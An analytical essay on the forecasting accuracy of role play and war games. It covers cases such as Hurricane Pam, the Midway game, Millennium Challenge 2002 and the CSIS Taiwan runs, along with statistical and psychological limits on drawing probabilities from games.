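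Averaging the experts' forecasts helped a great deal because some were too optimistic and others too pessimistic. The average had a smaller error than the typical individual on all 13 issues. The experts' largest collective error was on the goal for 2100. They expected little more than a qualitative aim, but the governments agreed on net zero emissions.

A role-play forecast of Paris from one group would therefore have needed an error below about 19 points to be more accurate than the midpoint. The average of many groups would have needed an error below 15 points to be more accurate than an online questionnaire, which costs much less than assembling 16 delegations ten times. World Climate could not have produced such a forecast in its current form, because its players decide on emissions, forests and money and never discuss most of the 13 issues.

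Very small differences in score would not mean much, because people disagree about what the Paris text says. When Sprinz and colleagues asked outside experts to code it, six replied, and their answers spanned more than 20 points on eight of the 13 issues. The researchers then coded the text themselves. They had also built or run the models, so a neutral panel would have been preferable.

The modellers did better on the simpler question of whether talks would fail. Before Copenhagen, Stokman used the Exchange Model to identify two disputes that would block a comprehensive treaty, and Bueno de Mesquita was similarly pessimistic. According to Climate Home News' *‘Predictioneers’ forecast Paris climate talks outcome with game theory*, Stokman expected a weak, voluntary agreement instead. That forecast was correct, whereas the designers of the 2008 game had scripted the opposite outcome for Copenhagen.

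### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

Most climate forecasts take decades to check, but the scenario in a Louisiana disaster exercise could be checked against a real hurricane after 13 months. In July 2004, officials from 50 organisations spent five days in Baton Rouge planning their response to an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam. The official release, *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004), describes winds of 120 miles per hour, up to 20 inches of rain, water pouring over the levees around New Orleans and the evacuation of more than a million people. Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005.

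Much of the physical scenario was close to what happened in Katrina, which brought about 18 inches of rain. Pam's designers expected it to take more than 30 days to pump out the city, and it took 43. They were right about the flooding but only partly right about its cause. In Pam the water rose over the levees, but in Katrina levees and floodwalls also gave way, which the planners had not anticipated, according to *Hurricane Pam Exercise*.

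CBS News reported that Pam's planners had projected 61,290 deaths, about 40 times Katrina's actual toll, which the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006) put at more than 1,500. Part of the gap comes from the choice of storm. According to testimony to the same committee, the designers made Pam slow-moving to create catastrophic conditions, because a slow hurricane builds up a higher surge and most storm victims drown. Katrina moved faster. But a death toll also depends on who leaves and who gets rescued, which are much harder to calculate than rainfall.

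Meteorologists and engineers supplied all of these numbers before the officials arrived, so none came from the role play, just as the designers of pandemic exercises supplied the death rates. The officials produced plans. Mother Jones' *Remembering Hurricane Pam* (2005) lists shelters with supplies for 100 days, search and rescue teams, and a way to move people out of danger, with an estimate that 100,000 people in New Orleans would not have cars.

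As forecasts of what the agencies would do, those plans were poor. Tens of thousands of people along the Gulf Coast went without basic essentials for almost a week after Katrina. This judgement is harsh, because the planners were still working on the project when the storm arrived, and a plan is a statement of intent. Still, officials who describe their response in an exercise are in effect predicting their own behaviour, and in this case those predictions were much less accurate than the weather model's rain forecast.

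### How little has been scored

Climate exercises provide very little evidence about the accuracy of role play. There is only an unscored remark about first-round pledges and one war game whose organisers gave two different accounts of how it ended. Hurricane Pam was a fairer test of the scenario than of the players, and *Predicting Paris* had no players. This evidence doesn't contradict Green's finding that role play predicts the outcomes of conflicts more accurately than unaided judgement, but it doesn't extend that finding to negotiations among many countries.

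Better evidence would be easy to collect. Under the Paris Agreement, governments submit new pledges every five years, and World Climate facilitators already type each team's pledges into a computer. They could save the first-round figures from a few hundred sessions held before the next deadline, average them by country, and compare them with what the governments submit. The averages would be useful as forecasts only if they came closer to the actual pledges than a simple guess that each government will go slightly further than it did last time.

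## Umpires and rules: war games compared with later wars

Mock climate summits can use the C-ROADS climate model to work out the effects of players' decisions because scientists largely agree on how carbon moves between air, land and ocean. War gamers have no such agreement about how combat works, so the people who write the rules or umpire the moves have far more influence over the result. When a war game seems to have foreseen a war, the prediction may have come from them rather than from the players.

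### How rules and umpires decide a battle

The simplest rigid method is a combat table. The umpire divides the attacker's strength by the defender's and looks up the losses for that ratio. The same ratio always produces the same losses, so the game can be no better than the formulas behind the table. Rubel made this argument in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), when he headed the wargaming department at the US Naval War College.

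Designers have disagreed widely about those formulas. Curry (2020), in *Professional Wargaming*, compared declassified army games from the 1970s and 1980s, including four that covered the same event, a Soviet T-62 tank firing at a stationary British Chieftain tank 750 metres away.

| Game | Chance of destroying the Chieftain | Time covered |
|---|---|---|
| British Army Desert Wargame (UK, 1978) | 96% | One shot |
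| Firefight (US, 1976) | 69% | 40 seconds |
| Contact! (Canada, 1980) | 50% | 30 seconds |
| Dunn Kempf (US, 1977) | 6% | 30 seconds |

The Canadian designers developed Contact! from Dunn Kempf, and the two games use turns of the same length. But a Chieftain tank that stays under fire for five turns has a 3% chance of surviving in Contact! and a 73% chance in Dunn Kempf. Officers trained on these games would have learned opposite lessons about leaving a tank in the open. Curry doesn't say which figure was closer to real combat, but he cites historical research that found soldiers shoot about ten times worse in battle than in realistic exercises, with an even larger gap between battle and the firing range. Designers who relied on range results would therefore have made weapons too deadly.

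Many designers add dice. Rubel thinks dice are reasonable for events that depend on chance, such as whether a radar detects a ship. He objects when they stand in for everything the designer has not modelled, such as crews' skill or luck. In a board game at the College, a small Red fleet scored a hit only when its player rolled a one or a two on a ten-sided die. The player rolled five hits in a row and heavily defeated a larger Blue fleet, and a Blue player complained that this was "a dice game, not a capabilities game".

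The chance of five such rolls in a row is 0.2⁵, or about three in 10,000, but a game with 200 of these rolls would contain a run of five about 5% of the time. Most organisers play a game only once, so they can't tell a freak result from a typical one.

Free umpires can avoid freak results, but they often have other aims. Rubel explains that they may choose the situation the sponsors need next, then set the battle losses that would lead to it. He imagines two games in which several ships of the same type sink. In one, the umpires are testing the ships' defences, and in the other they sink the ships so that players have losses to report. Anyone who counted both games as evidence that the ships were vulnerable would be misled. Rubel concludes that freely umpired games can reveal defects in a plan but can't show who would win.

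Umpires may also play roles in the game. In the College's Global War Game of 2000, the organisers played America's national leaders and, under pressure from the game's directors, approved military action very quickly. The Blue players struck first and won decisively, and the official report praised fast decision-making. Rubel, who watched the game, thought that conclusion was worthless because the leaders had acted unrealistically fast.

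Players also bias the results. According to Rubel, they tend to be more aggressive than real commanders, because no lives are at stake and they don't have to face the consequences after the game ends. In Cold War games, Blue players often lost their amphibious ships by leaving them in exposed positions. A forecaster who took such games at face value would probably expect too many attacks and too many heavy losses.

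### The Japanese game before Midway

In the popular account, Japanese umpires rejected a war game's correct forecast of the Battle of Midway, where American aircraft sank Japan's carriers a month later. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1* says that the officer playing the American side did exactly what Admiral Nimitz later did, but the umpire ruled his moves "impossible" and restored the Japanese losses.

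The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) gives a more complicated account. Japanese commanders played the game aboard the battleship *Yamato* on 1–4 May 1942. The American player sent land-based bombers from Midway against the carriers, and dice rolls produced nine hits, enough to sink *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who was running the game, reduced the hits to three. This saved *Akagi*. *Kaga* stayed sunk but reappeared in a later game about another operation.

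Ugaki's ruling was defensible, because in the real battle B-17 bombers from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers and hit nothing. Dive bombers from American carriers sank them, so the dice roll matched the carriers lost but not the kind of attack that sank them.

Rubel also defends the ruling, but finds a more serious failure elsewhere in the game. Somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers while they were attacking Midway. The planners didn't change the plan, or even search the area more thoroughly. The question was a valuable warning and came close to what happened, but it wasn't a result of playing out the game. The popular version seems to merge it with the ruling on the bombers.

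The whole story also depends on Fuchida Mitsuo, an airman who took part in the game and co-wrote a book about Midway in 1951. No records of the game survive. Historians have since shown that he was wrong about how close the Japanese carriers were to launching their aircraft when the dive bombers arrived, and that he falsely claimed to have attended Japan's surrender. His account of the game is therefore a poor basis for a claim about forecasting, though these errors aren't enough to dismiss it.

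### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge, which the US military held in July and August 2002 to test new ways of fighting, is much better documented. US Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* counts more than 13,500 military personnel at 25 locations, some in live manoeuvres and others in computer simulations. The scenario was a war in the Persian Gulf in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the Red forces. According to The Spokesman-Review, the general in charge of the exercise had promised "free play" in which Red could win.

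The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability Low Tech Warfare* (2024) repeats the best-known part of the story, that Red defeated an American naval battle group in ten minutes by attacking from commercial ships and using other unconventional means. In the usual account, the organisers then brought the fleet back and made sure Red lost.

Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, confirms that the organisers overruled the result. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare first judged the damage from the simulation's data. The organisers then ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. According to Van Riper, they based the number on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF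 to continue the exercise".

His report describes the strike as a combined surface, air and missile attack, which is less low-tech than most retellings suggest. Red's communications were simpler. It sent its most sensitive messages by courier and directed aircraft with lights from the control towers. Van Riper had also wanted to fire missiles from unidentified merchant ships before the exercise began, but the organisers refused.

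The computer simulation had also favoured Red, because a fault kept Blue's defences from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The naval officer later removed every hit by such a missile, which was generous to Blue, and found that Blue would have lost only one fewer ship, the cruiser *Antietam*.

The start of the exercise may have helped Red more. The organisers skipped 17 days and did not let Red interfere with Blue's deployment during them. Van Riper lists this as a handicap because he could not lay mines or harass the approaching ships. But skipping those days also meant that the American fleet was already inside the Gulf, and presumably within easy reach, when he struck.

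Van Riper stopped making Red's main decisions on 29 July. The exercise director began sending orders to Van Riper's chief of staff because Red's simulated defences were blocking live operations that had to happen on schedule. Red had to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. The organisers refused Red's requests to use chemical weapons and scripted the surrender of two of the four islands that Blue planned to attack. They also scripted the Red commander's location each day until a planned raid killed him on 9 August. Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors than would have existed even if the first 50 had arrived a year early.

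Van Riper had an interest in showing that he had been cheated, and he calls his evaluations subjective. But he reproduces the organisers' messages, and the command later conceded that it had scripted the end of the exercise to ensure a Blue victory. AFCEA, a trade publisher, reported that the experiment had "tested and validated" the new concepts. The second half could not have validated them, because the script would have produced a Blue victory even if the concepts were bad.

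The organisers had done something similar a year earlier, in an exercise called Unified Vision 2001. They told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, although the Blue commander never knew where they were. War on the Rocks explains that the organisers assumed future American sensors would find the missiles. The exercise therefore reported an assumption about future technology as a result.

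The game usefully showed that a fleet in a narrow sea might be unable to stop many missiles at once, but it did not show how likely such an attack is. The National Security Archive quotes the journalist Nate Jones, who obtained Van Riper's report, as saying that the findings foreshadowed the challenges of the 2003 invasion of Iraq and later conflicts. This is too generous if it means that the game forecast those challenges. Iraq made no comparable attack on the American fleet, the invading army reached Baghdad in about three weeks, and the later insurgency was a different problem.

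### Three games before the First World War

Grierson's 1905 game now looks much less prophetic than it does in the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook. The handbook credits the game with anticipating the Schlieffen plan, but the German march through Belgium was a condition of the scenario, so neither the players nor the umpires discovered it. Halstead showed this from War Office records in *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*.

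The script also contained important errors. It had Germany enter Belgium several months into the war with about seven corps, but in 1914 Germany invaded at the start of the war with a far larger force. The game ended with the French and British armies intact, contrary to the common claim that France fell before the British could help. British and Belgian troops had just disrupted the German advance by capturing the town of Ciney, although the director judged that they could not have held it.

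Halstead found no direct link between the game and the revision of Britain's mobilisation plans in 1910. But the belief that Britain would have plenty of time to send an army outlasted the game and took years to dispel. It came from the scenario's late invasion date, not from anything the players had shown.

In the same year, Field Marshal von Schlieffen tested his plan to sweep through Belgium. His senior staff prepared four French counterattacks and played three of them. One historian argues that Schlieffen deliberately left out the French response he considered most dangerous. Schlieffen also designed the plan for a war against France alone, but in 1914 his successor used a version of it in a war against France and Russia. The German defeat on the Marne therefore does not reliably show how accurate the game was.

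In the Russian game, held in Kiev in April 1914, the Germans attacked first. They nearly defeated one Russian army and retreated only after they had to send three corps west to face the British. In the real campaign, Germany moved two corps the other way, from France to East Prussia. The Russian invasion of East Prussia was just beginning when play ended, so the game did not show how the Germans could defeat two invading Russian armies separately, as happened that August. Writers on war games say that it did, and the game has a reputation as an ignored warning.

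The players did better against Austria-Hungary. Their forces were surrounding Lemberg when the game ended, and the real Russian army captured the city in September 1914. But the organisers had placed the opposing armies using the Austrian mobilisation plan, which Russian intelligence had obtained, so the match was probably due as much to spying as to the players. The Russian general staff had also arranged the game to persuade doubtful generals that its war plan was sound, and therefore had little reason to let the plan fail.

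### Nimitz and the war with Japan

Nimitz's remark that only the kamikaze attacks had surprised the navy can be checked against the Naval War College's 1936 rules, which survive. Curry, who has replayed many of the old naval games, compared these rules and their scenarios with the war. The games were designed for a decisive battle between battleships, fought mostly by day, with aircraft in a minor role and the admiral controlling the whole fleet. The war depended on air power and many smaller battles, often at night, in which junior commanders had to act for themselves. Convoys were also very important in the war, but did not appear in these games.

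The rules also left out a torpedo carried by Japanese ships, later known as the Long Lance, which had a range of 20,000 metres. Until 1943 the US Navy didn't know about this range and blamed submarines for the hits on its cruisers. Curry attributes the omission to poor intelligence, since designers can't write rules for a weapon they have never heard of. That is fair to the designers, but the omission is still a forecasting error.

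Curry warns against judging the games by their rules alone, since the designers had to provide for unlikely battles and sometimes chose unlikely scenarios on purpose. Rubel writes that play in game after game during the 1920s and 1930s indicated that the fleet would need bases in the Marshall, Caroline and Mariana islands before it could relieve the Philippines. Many officers preferred to sail directly to the Philippines from Pearl Harbor, and the navy took years to give up the idea. In 1944 American forces did advance through the Marshalls and Marianas.

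This is a success, since the results predated the war and contradicted what many officers wanted to hear. It is less impressive as a forecast because the navy was partly predicting its own behaviour and could use the games to choose its route. The College's games were a good guide to geography and logistics, but a worse one to what the fighting would be like.

Nimitz was not a neutral judge of the games either, so his famous remark about them is better read as a graduate's tribute than as an evaluation. He had studied at the College in the early 1920s, and in a 1965 letter to its president, Charles Melson, he credited it with whatever success he had achieved in strategy and tactics.

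### Vietnam, Iraq and Ukraine

The Sigma games of 1964 are a stronger case. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff held two, in April and September, to explore whether gradually increasing military pressure would make North Vietnam stop supporting the war in the South. The American officials who played North Vietnam escalated in response and did not give in. The organisers described this in classified reports before the United States began sustained bombing in March 1965, and North Vietnam then behaved much as the players had.

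So the forecast came before the events, the players made the decision, and Hanoi could have proved them wrong by backing down. But a State Department study had reached a similar conclusion early in 1964 without role play, so the games may have added little accuracy, although they probably made the conclusion more vivid for the senior officials who took part. The games also covered only the early stages of the war and did not settle how long each side would keep fighting.

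Desert Crossing, in June 1999, was closer to a tabletop exercise. US Central Command brought together about 70 officials to discuss what would happen in Iraq after Saddam Hussein. The declassified report gave three warnings that proved correct after the 2003 invasion: removing him would not guarantee stability, rival groups might compete for power along ethnic and religious lines, and neighbouring countries might interfere.

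The warning was good, but it is hard to score because the report listed dangers without saying how likely each one was. The planning also assumed about 400,000 troops, far more than the United States sent, so the officials were worrying about a different occupation. Their pessimism looks wise because the real occupation had fewer soldiers to keep order, but the exercise didn't predict that the United States would choose the smaller force. An expert on Iraq could also have written much the same list without taking part in the exercise.

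Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, staff and students at the US Marine Corps University played out such an invasion. In their game, Russia gained ground but did not win quickly. This was a better forecast than that of many Western officials, who expected Kyiv to fall within days. The game covered only the opening phase, so it gave no forecast of Russia's retreat from Kyiv about five weeks into the war or of the long fight that followed.

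The organisers published their account on 2 March 2022, when readers already knew that the Russian advance had slowed. There is no reason to think they changed the result. But if Kyiv had fallen, they might never have published the account, and nobody would now count the game as a miss.

An older game about Ukraine shows how much a game's apparent accuracy can depend on when someone compares it with events. *Millennium Wars: Ukraine*, a board game from 2003, assumed that Russia would send perhaps 150,000 troops and that NATO would immediately commit as many. In 2020, Curry called the assumed scale completely wrong because the war that began in 2014 involved mostly small units. Russia then invaded with at least 150,000 troops in 2022, which made the game roughly right about Russia, though its assumption about NATO was still wrong.

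### Why famous successes don't give a hit rate

Nobody can calculate a hit rate for war games, because nobody knows how many have failed as forecasts. If armed forces had played 1,000 games about possible wars, and one in a hundred resembled a later event by luck alone, there would be ten impressive stories even if war games had no predictive value. The true rate could also be much better than the stories suggest, because some good forecasts may still be classified.

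Missing records are a serious obstacle to comparing war games with later wars. Curry reports that most operational-level games from the Cold War are still classified, lost or otherwise unavailable. The German general staff burned most copies of its old deployment plans, and the notes on Schlieffen's game survived by chance in the participants' private papers.

Curry's review of errors doesn't provide the missing rate either, because he chose examples that show errors. In one, he calculates that until the mid-1970s a Soviet invasion of Western Europe would have run out of supplies in three days, because a division had only about 250 vehicles to carry them. By 1980 it had 1,500. None of the Cold War games he could examine reflected the shortage, which he discovered by playing a hobby game with detailed supply rules. The invasion never happened, so his three-day figure is also untested.

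Even a well-documented military failure may not be a fair test of the war games that preceded it. American officers ran eight major tabletop war games to prepare for Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, which failed to break through. Some Ukrainian officials concluded that the games had been useless. As Halstead notes, defenders of war games replied that Ukraine had not followed the plan the games produced. If they are right, the offensive is weak evidence of whether the plan would have worked.

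A complete register of war games would solve part of this problem. Before each game, the organisers would record the question, the possible answers and the prediction from a simple alternative method. Afterwards they would add the outcome, whether it came from the players, the rules, the dice or an umpire, and every overturned ruling. Years later, independent scorers would compare the entries with events. The register would give a hit rate and show whether freely umpired games do worse than rigid ones, which is currently unknown.

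Rubel might be sceptical of the register, since he rejects counting results across games with different purposes. He describes a military organisation that gave findings more weight the more often they came up. In practice it was counting comments from the same senior experts, who attended one game after another. The register would avoid this mistake because it would score each game against a real event instead of counting how often games agree. A bigger limitation is that most of the wars people play never happen, so most entries would stay blank and the register would take a long time to become useful.

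### Whether a war game needs to predict

Many practitioners would say that this scoring misses the purpose of war games. Peter Perla, whose *The Art of Wargaming* (1990) is a standard text, values games for what they teach about human decisions and does not treat their outcomes as forecasts. Thomas Schelling argued that nobody, however careful or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent can supply those things, as Van Riper did with his missile strike. The exercise's planners had evidently not prepared for it, and the discovery was useful whether or not anyone would ever attempt such an attack.

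Rubel agrees that a war game can never truly predict, because too many accidents shape a war, but he thinks games still need predictive value. Most games are about the future, and commanders use them to choose between actions. To do that, commanders need to know what each action is likely to lead to, so they make worse decisions if they learn false causes and effects from a game.

Rubel's position seems stronger once a game influences spending or plans. A navy can't prepare for every possibility players think of. If it moves its ships because of Van Riper's strike, it is assuming such an attack is likely enough to matter, which the game can't show. Schelling's argument still holds for the earlier step of identifying what to worry about.

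In *The War Game* (1979), Brewer and the economist Martin Shubik made the more practical complaint that the American military relied on models and games that it documented poorly and seldom validated. Perla's and Schelling's defence doesn't fully answer this. Organisers could check whether a game revealed possibilities that the planners had missed, for instance by asking the planners to list the possibilities they see beforehand, but organisers rarely do even that.

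Practitioners' own standards suggest that the complaint is still fair. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) reports the conditions that a group of experienced war gamers set for a valid game. The sponsor's aims must suit a game, the organisers must play it as designed and report it honestly, and the sponsor must accept it as valid. The group called these conditions necessary but insufficient, and none of them requires the results to resemble later events.

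Their advice on design would still have prevented some of the failures in Millennium Challenge. They recommend that Blue be able to lose, that an independent board review the adjudication, and that sponsors play Red but never umpire. The senior mentor of the Blue side there helped set battlefield conditions after 29 July and took control of the location of Red's chemical weapons.

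## Getting a probability out of a game

Few war games produce a number that anyone could score later. To get one, an organiser can play the game many times and count how often each outcome occurs, or ask people for their probabilities before and after play. The accuracy of the count depends on how closely the game resembles the world. The problem with asking people is that imagining an event makes it seem more likely, as psychologists have known since the 1970s.

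### What a count of runs can measure

Suppose one group plays the border exercise and closes the border. The organisers want to know what share of groups would do the same if the exercise could be repeated endlessly with different groups.

Before the run, analysts might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for the share of runs that end in a closure, which statisticians call a uniform prior. A closure is four times as probable if the share is 0.8 as it is if the share is 0.2, so after one closure, 0.8 becomes four times as credible as 0.2. Applying this reasoning to every possible share gives a probability of x² that the true share lies below x. This probability is 0.025 when x is about 0.16 and 0.975 when x is about 0.99, so there is a 95% chance that the true share lies between those two values. A single run therefore shows little more than that closures aren't extremely rare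 in this game.

For k closures in n runs, the same reasoning gives an average estimate of (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2), and the ranges narrow slowly as n increases.

| Runs | Runs ending in closure | Average estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.16–0.99 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.40–0.99 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.58 | 0.31–0.83 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.50–0.69 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.57–0.63 |

The range for ten runs is a little narrower than the 26% to 88% quoted earlier for Green's ten-run conflicts, because that calculation used a more cautious method with no prior. Both methods assume the runs are independent. If the same officials play ten times, they remember what they did last time, so the ten runs contain less information than the table implies.

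### From the game to the world

All of these ranges describe the game. The error in a forecast has a second part that no number of runs can reduce:

total error = (share in the sample − true share in the game) + (true share in the game − real probability)

Suppose the real chance of a border closure is 30%, but the briefing makes players nervous enough to close the border 60% of the time. Increasing the number of runs from ten to a thousand will narrow the range around 60% without correcting the error. This matters more now that language models make it easy to run a game many times. A narrow range from a thousand simulated cabinets can be mistaken for knowledge of what a real cabinet would do, although the runs share one script and often one model.

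The only way to estimate the second part of the error is to compare games with real decisions, and Green's eight conflicts are the best data for that. If we treat the share of runs that reached the real decision as the game's probability for that decision, the average squared gap between that probability and 1 is 0.18 for role play. It is 0.51 for unaided judgement and 0.52 for giving every option an equal chance. A full Brier score would also count the probabilities on the wrong options, which Green doesn't tabulate, but the difference between role play and the other two is large.

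The most common outcome's share of the runs may even have understated its probability. That outcome was correct in seven of the eight conflicts (88%), but in those seven it occurred in only 67% of the runs on average. With so few conflicts, this could easily be luck, because if the true rate were two thirds, a record at least this good would occur about 20% of the time.

A forecaster can also start from her own estimate and use the game to adjust it. Say she gives a border closure 30% and the other two options 35% each. She assumes that a run reaches the real decision 62% of the time, as in Green's experiments, and otherwise lands on either wrong option equally often (19% each). After one run that ends in closure, her probability should be

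(0.30 × 0.62) ÷ (0.30 × 0.62 + 0.70 × 0.19) = 58%

That change is sensible for one run, but if ten runs end with six closures and two of each alternative, repeating the calculation for every run raises her estimate to 98%, which is far too confident. The formula assumes that each run is independent evidence about the real government, but the runs aren't independent because all the groups work from the same description. It is safer to use the record of majority outcomes, which were correct in seven of eight conflicts. That gives (7 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2), or 80%, with a range of 52% to 97%, and applies only to disputes like Green's.

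### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) ran the best-known recent series of repeated war games at CSIS, a Washington research organisation. Their report, *The First Battle of the Next War*, covers 24 runs of a game about a Chinese amphibious invasion of Taiwan. In most scenarios the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, but their own losses ran to tens of thousands of troops, along with hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships.

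The 24 results can't simply be turned into a percentage, because the games used different assumptions. The team ran its base scenario, built from what it considered the most likely assumptions, only three times. The Debrief's *A Chinese Invasion of Taiwan Becomes Less Likely After Recent War Games* reports 18 runs with assumptions that favoured China, such as a late American response or an American long-range missile that could not hit ships. China's best result in those 18 runs was a stalemate, and three of them (17%) were decisive Chinese defeats.

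The other three runs covered the remaining scenario types in the University of Navarra's *Conflict in the Strait of Taiwan*: an optimistic one, one in which Taiwan fights alone, and one called "Ragnarok". China took the island when Taiwan fought alone. If the team had played that version ten times instead of once, China's share of victories would have risen sharply, but no one would have learned anything new about the war.

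Calculating an overall probability requires weighting each scenario by its likelihood. Suppose the defence succeeds 90% of the time if the United States fights and never if it stays out. If the chance of American intervention is 70%, the probability of a successful defence is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. If the chance is 50%, it is 45%. The game could provide at most the 90% figure, because the invasion and the president's decision on whether to intervene were assumptions in every run.

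Even for the base scenario, three runs that all ended the same way would leave a range of 0.40 to 0.99 for the probability of that outcome. The outcome held under many unfavourable assumptions but changed when the United States stayed out. This result is narrower than a probability but more useful, because it identifies the assumption that deserves planners' attention. Cancian and colleagues used the same rules in every run, so they could attribute changes in the outcome to the assumptions and the players. But an error in those rules, for instance about how many missiles a destroyer can stop, would have pushed all 24 runs the same way.

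CSIS ran 26 games for a later project on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, according to its *Report Launch*. These are large numbers for war games, though still small for measuring a probability.

### Games as experiments

Some political scientists avoid the problem of weights by changing one feature of a game and comparing the versions. They ask whether a particular weapon makes nuclear war more likely in play, rather than how likely nuclear war is. If players are generally too aggressive, they are probably too aggressive in both versions, so some of that bias cancels out when the researcher subtracts one result from the other.

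Comparing two versions of a scenario takes many games. If 60% of groups escalate in one version and 40% in the other, a researcher needs nearly 100 games of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting nearly 200 groups of officials is impractical.

Andrew Reddie, Bethany Goldblum and colleagues built SIGNAL, a war game that people could play online or on a board. Three players each lead a country and make its military, diplomatic and economic decisions. In some games, the nuclear-armed countries also have "tailored" nuclear weapons, such as low-yield warheads meant for limited strikes. Thousands of people have taken part in hundreds of games. The team also ran a survey in which people chose responses to similar scenarios without playing the game.

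The tailored weapons made escalation more likely in the survey, but the effect was smaller in the game. In both, people seemed to use the smaller weapons as a substitute for larger ones. The smaller effect in the game is the most interesting result for forecasters, because it means reading about a crisis and playing it can give different answers to the same question, as they did in Green's experiments. Green could check which answer was right, but Reddie and Goldblum can't because, as Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war* points out, only one country has ever used nuclear weapons in war, at a time when no other country had any.

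Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran a crisis game with 580 players to study hacking and nuclear weapons. Teams acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. Some learned that they could disrupt the enemy's nuclear command system, some that their own system was vulnerable, some both and some neither. Players mostly didn't fire first when their system was vulnerable, although many strategists had feared that a country in that position would do so before it lost the ability to fire at all. Teams that could attack the enemy's system were very willing to do so.

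Erik Lin-Greenberg had teams of national security professionals respond to the loss of an American aircraft, which carried a crew in some games and was a drone in others. The teams that lost a drone retaliated with more restraint. A real incident gives this result some support. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a planned air strike and said that the likely deaths would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. His stated reason is consistent with the games, but one incident can't confirm that losing a drone leads to more restraint than losing a crew, since nobody knows what Trump would have done if a crew had died.

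A forecaster could use such results to adjust an existing estimate, but not to produce the initial one. Someone who puts the chance of retaliation at 50% should lower it on learning that the lost aircraft had no crew. The experiment shows the direction of that change fairly reliably, but its size much less reliably.

### What imagining an event does to a forecast

It would take much less effort to play once and then ask the players how likely each outcome is. Their answers would draw on everything they know as well as on the game. But players spend a long time imagining one course of events, which could distort their estimates.

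In a 1978 paper in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, John Carroll tested whether imagining an event makes people think it more likely. Just before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked some people to imagine watching Jimmy Carter win and others to imagine watching Gerald Ford win. Each group gave its imagined winner a better chance than the other group did. In a second experiment, people who imagined a successful season for a college football team became more likely to predict one. Carroll gave participants no new information about the candidates or the team.

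Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982) found the same for events in people's own lives. Participants who imagined being arrested, for example, thought it more likely to happen to them than participants who only received information about such arrests. The researchers also went to homes in Arizona before cable television arrived there, where they described the service's benefits to some residents and asked others to imagine enjoying them. About 47% of those who imagined the benefits later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the rest.

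Role-play may change what officials later do, which complicates using them as forecasters. In the cable experiment, residents who imagined having cable were right to think they were more likely to get it, because the exercise led more of them to subscribe. A minister who spends a day closing an imaginary border may likewise be quicker to close the real one. Her higher estimate of a closure would then be more accurate because the game had changed her behaviour, even if it taught her nothing about the crisis.

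Carroll attributed his results to the availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described a few years earlier. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind, and a scene they have just pictured comes to mind easily. Later work by Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) supports this explanation. When students imagined catching a fictitious disease with concrete symptoms, such as headaches, their estimates of catching it rose. When the symptoms were vague and hard to picture, trying to imagine the disease lowered their estimates. A smooth, realistic exercise could therefore raise players' estimates and a confusing one could lower them, even if the scenarios were equally probable.

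Details add to the problem because they make a story more persuasive but less probable. In the border exercise, "the neighbour closes the border after a child dies in a frontier town and the opposition calls for a vote of confidence" can easily seem more likely than "the neighbour closes the border", although it can't be, because every case of the first is also a case of the second.

### Too many likely futures

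An obvious remedy is to play or imagine several different futures, so that no single one dominates. Philip Tetlock tested this in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). One exercise concerned Canada, where Quebec had come close to voting for independence in 1995. Political experts considered detailed scenarios in which the country broke up and others in which it held together, and gave probabilities for each.

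The experts' probabilities added up to more than one because they found something persuasive in each scenario and raised its probability without lowering the others enough. This error was largest among the experts Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and qualify their views. They had been better forecasters than the "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, but their willingness to entertain other possibilities made them more prone to this error. On Tetlock's account, the exercises hurt the foxes' forecasts more than they helped.

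Dividing each probability by their sum makes the total 100%, but it doesn't necessarily restore the original accuracy. Suppose a forecaster starts with 50% for an open border, 30% for screening and 20% for closure. After playing through all three outcomes, she gives 60%, 50% and 40%, which add up to 150%. Dividing by 1.5 gives 40%, 33% and 27%.

| Forecast (open, screen, close) | Brier score if the border stays open | Brier score if it closes |
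|---|---|---|
| Before play: 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| After play, corrected: 40%, 33%, 27% | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The corrected forecast is coherent but flatter than her original. It scores better if the border closes and worse if it stays open. Flattening helps forecasters who were overconfident, as many experts are, but harms those whose first estimates were about right, which may be why it hurt the foxes. The organisers can't tell from the total alone whether flattening helped, so they would have to score both sets of forecasts against events.

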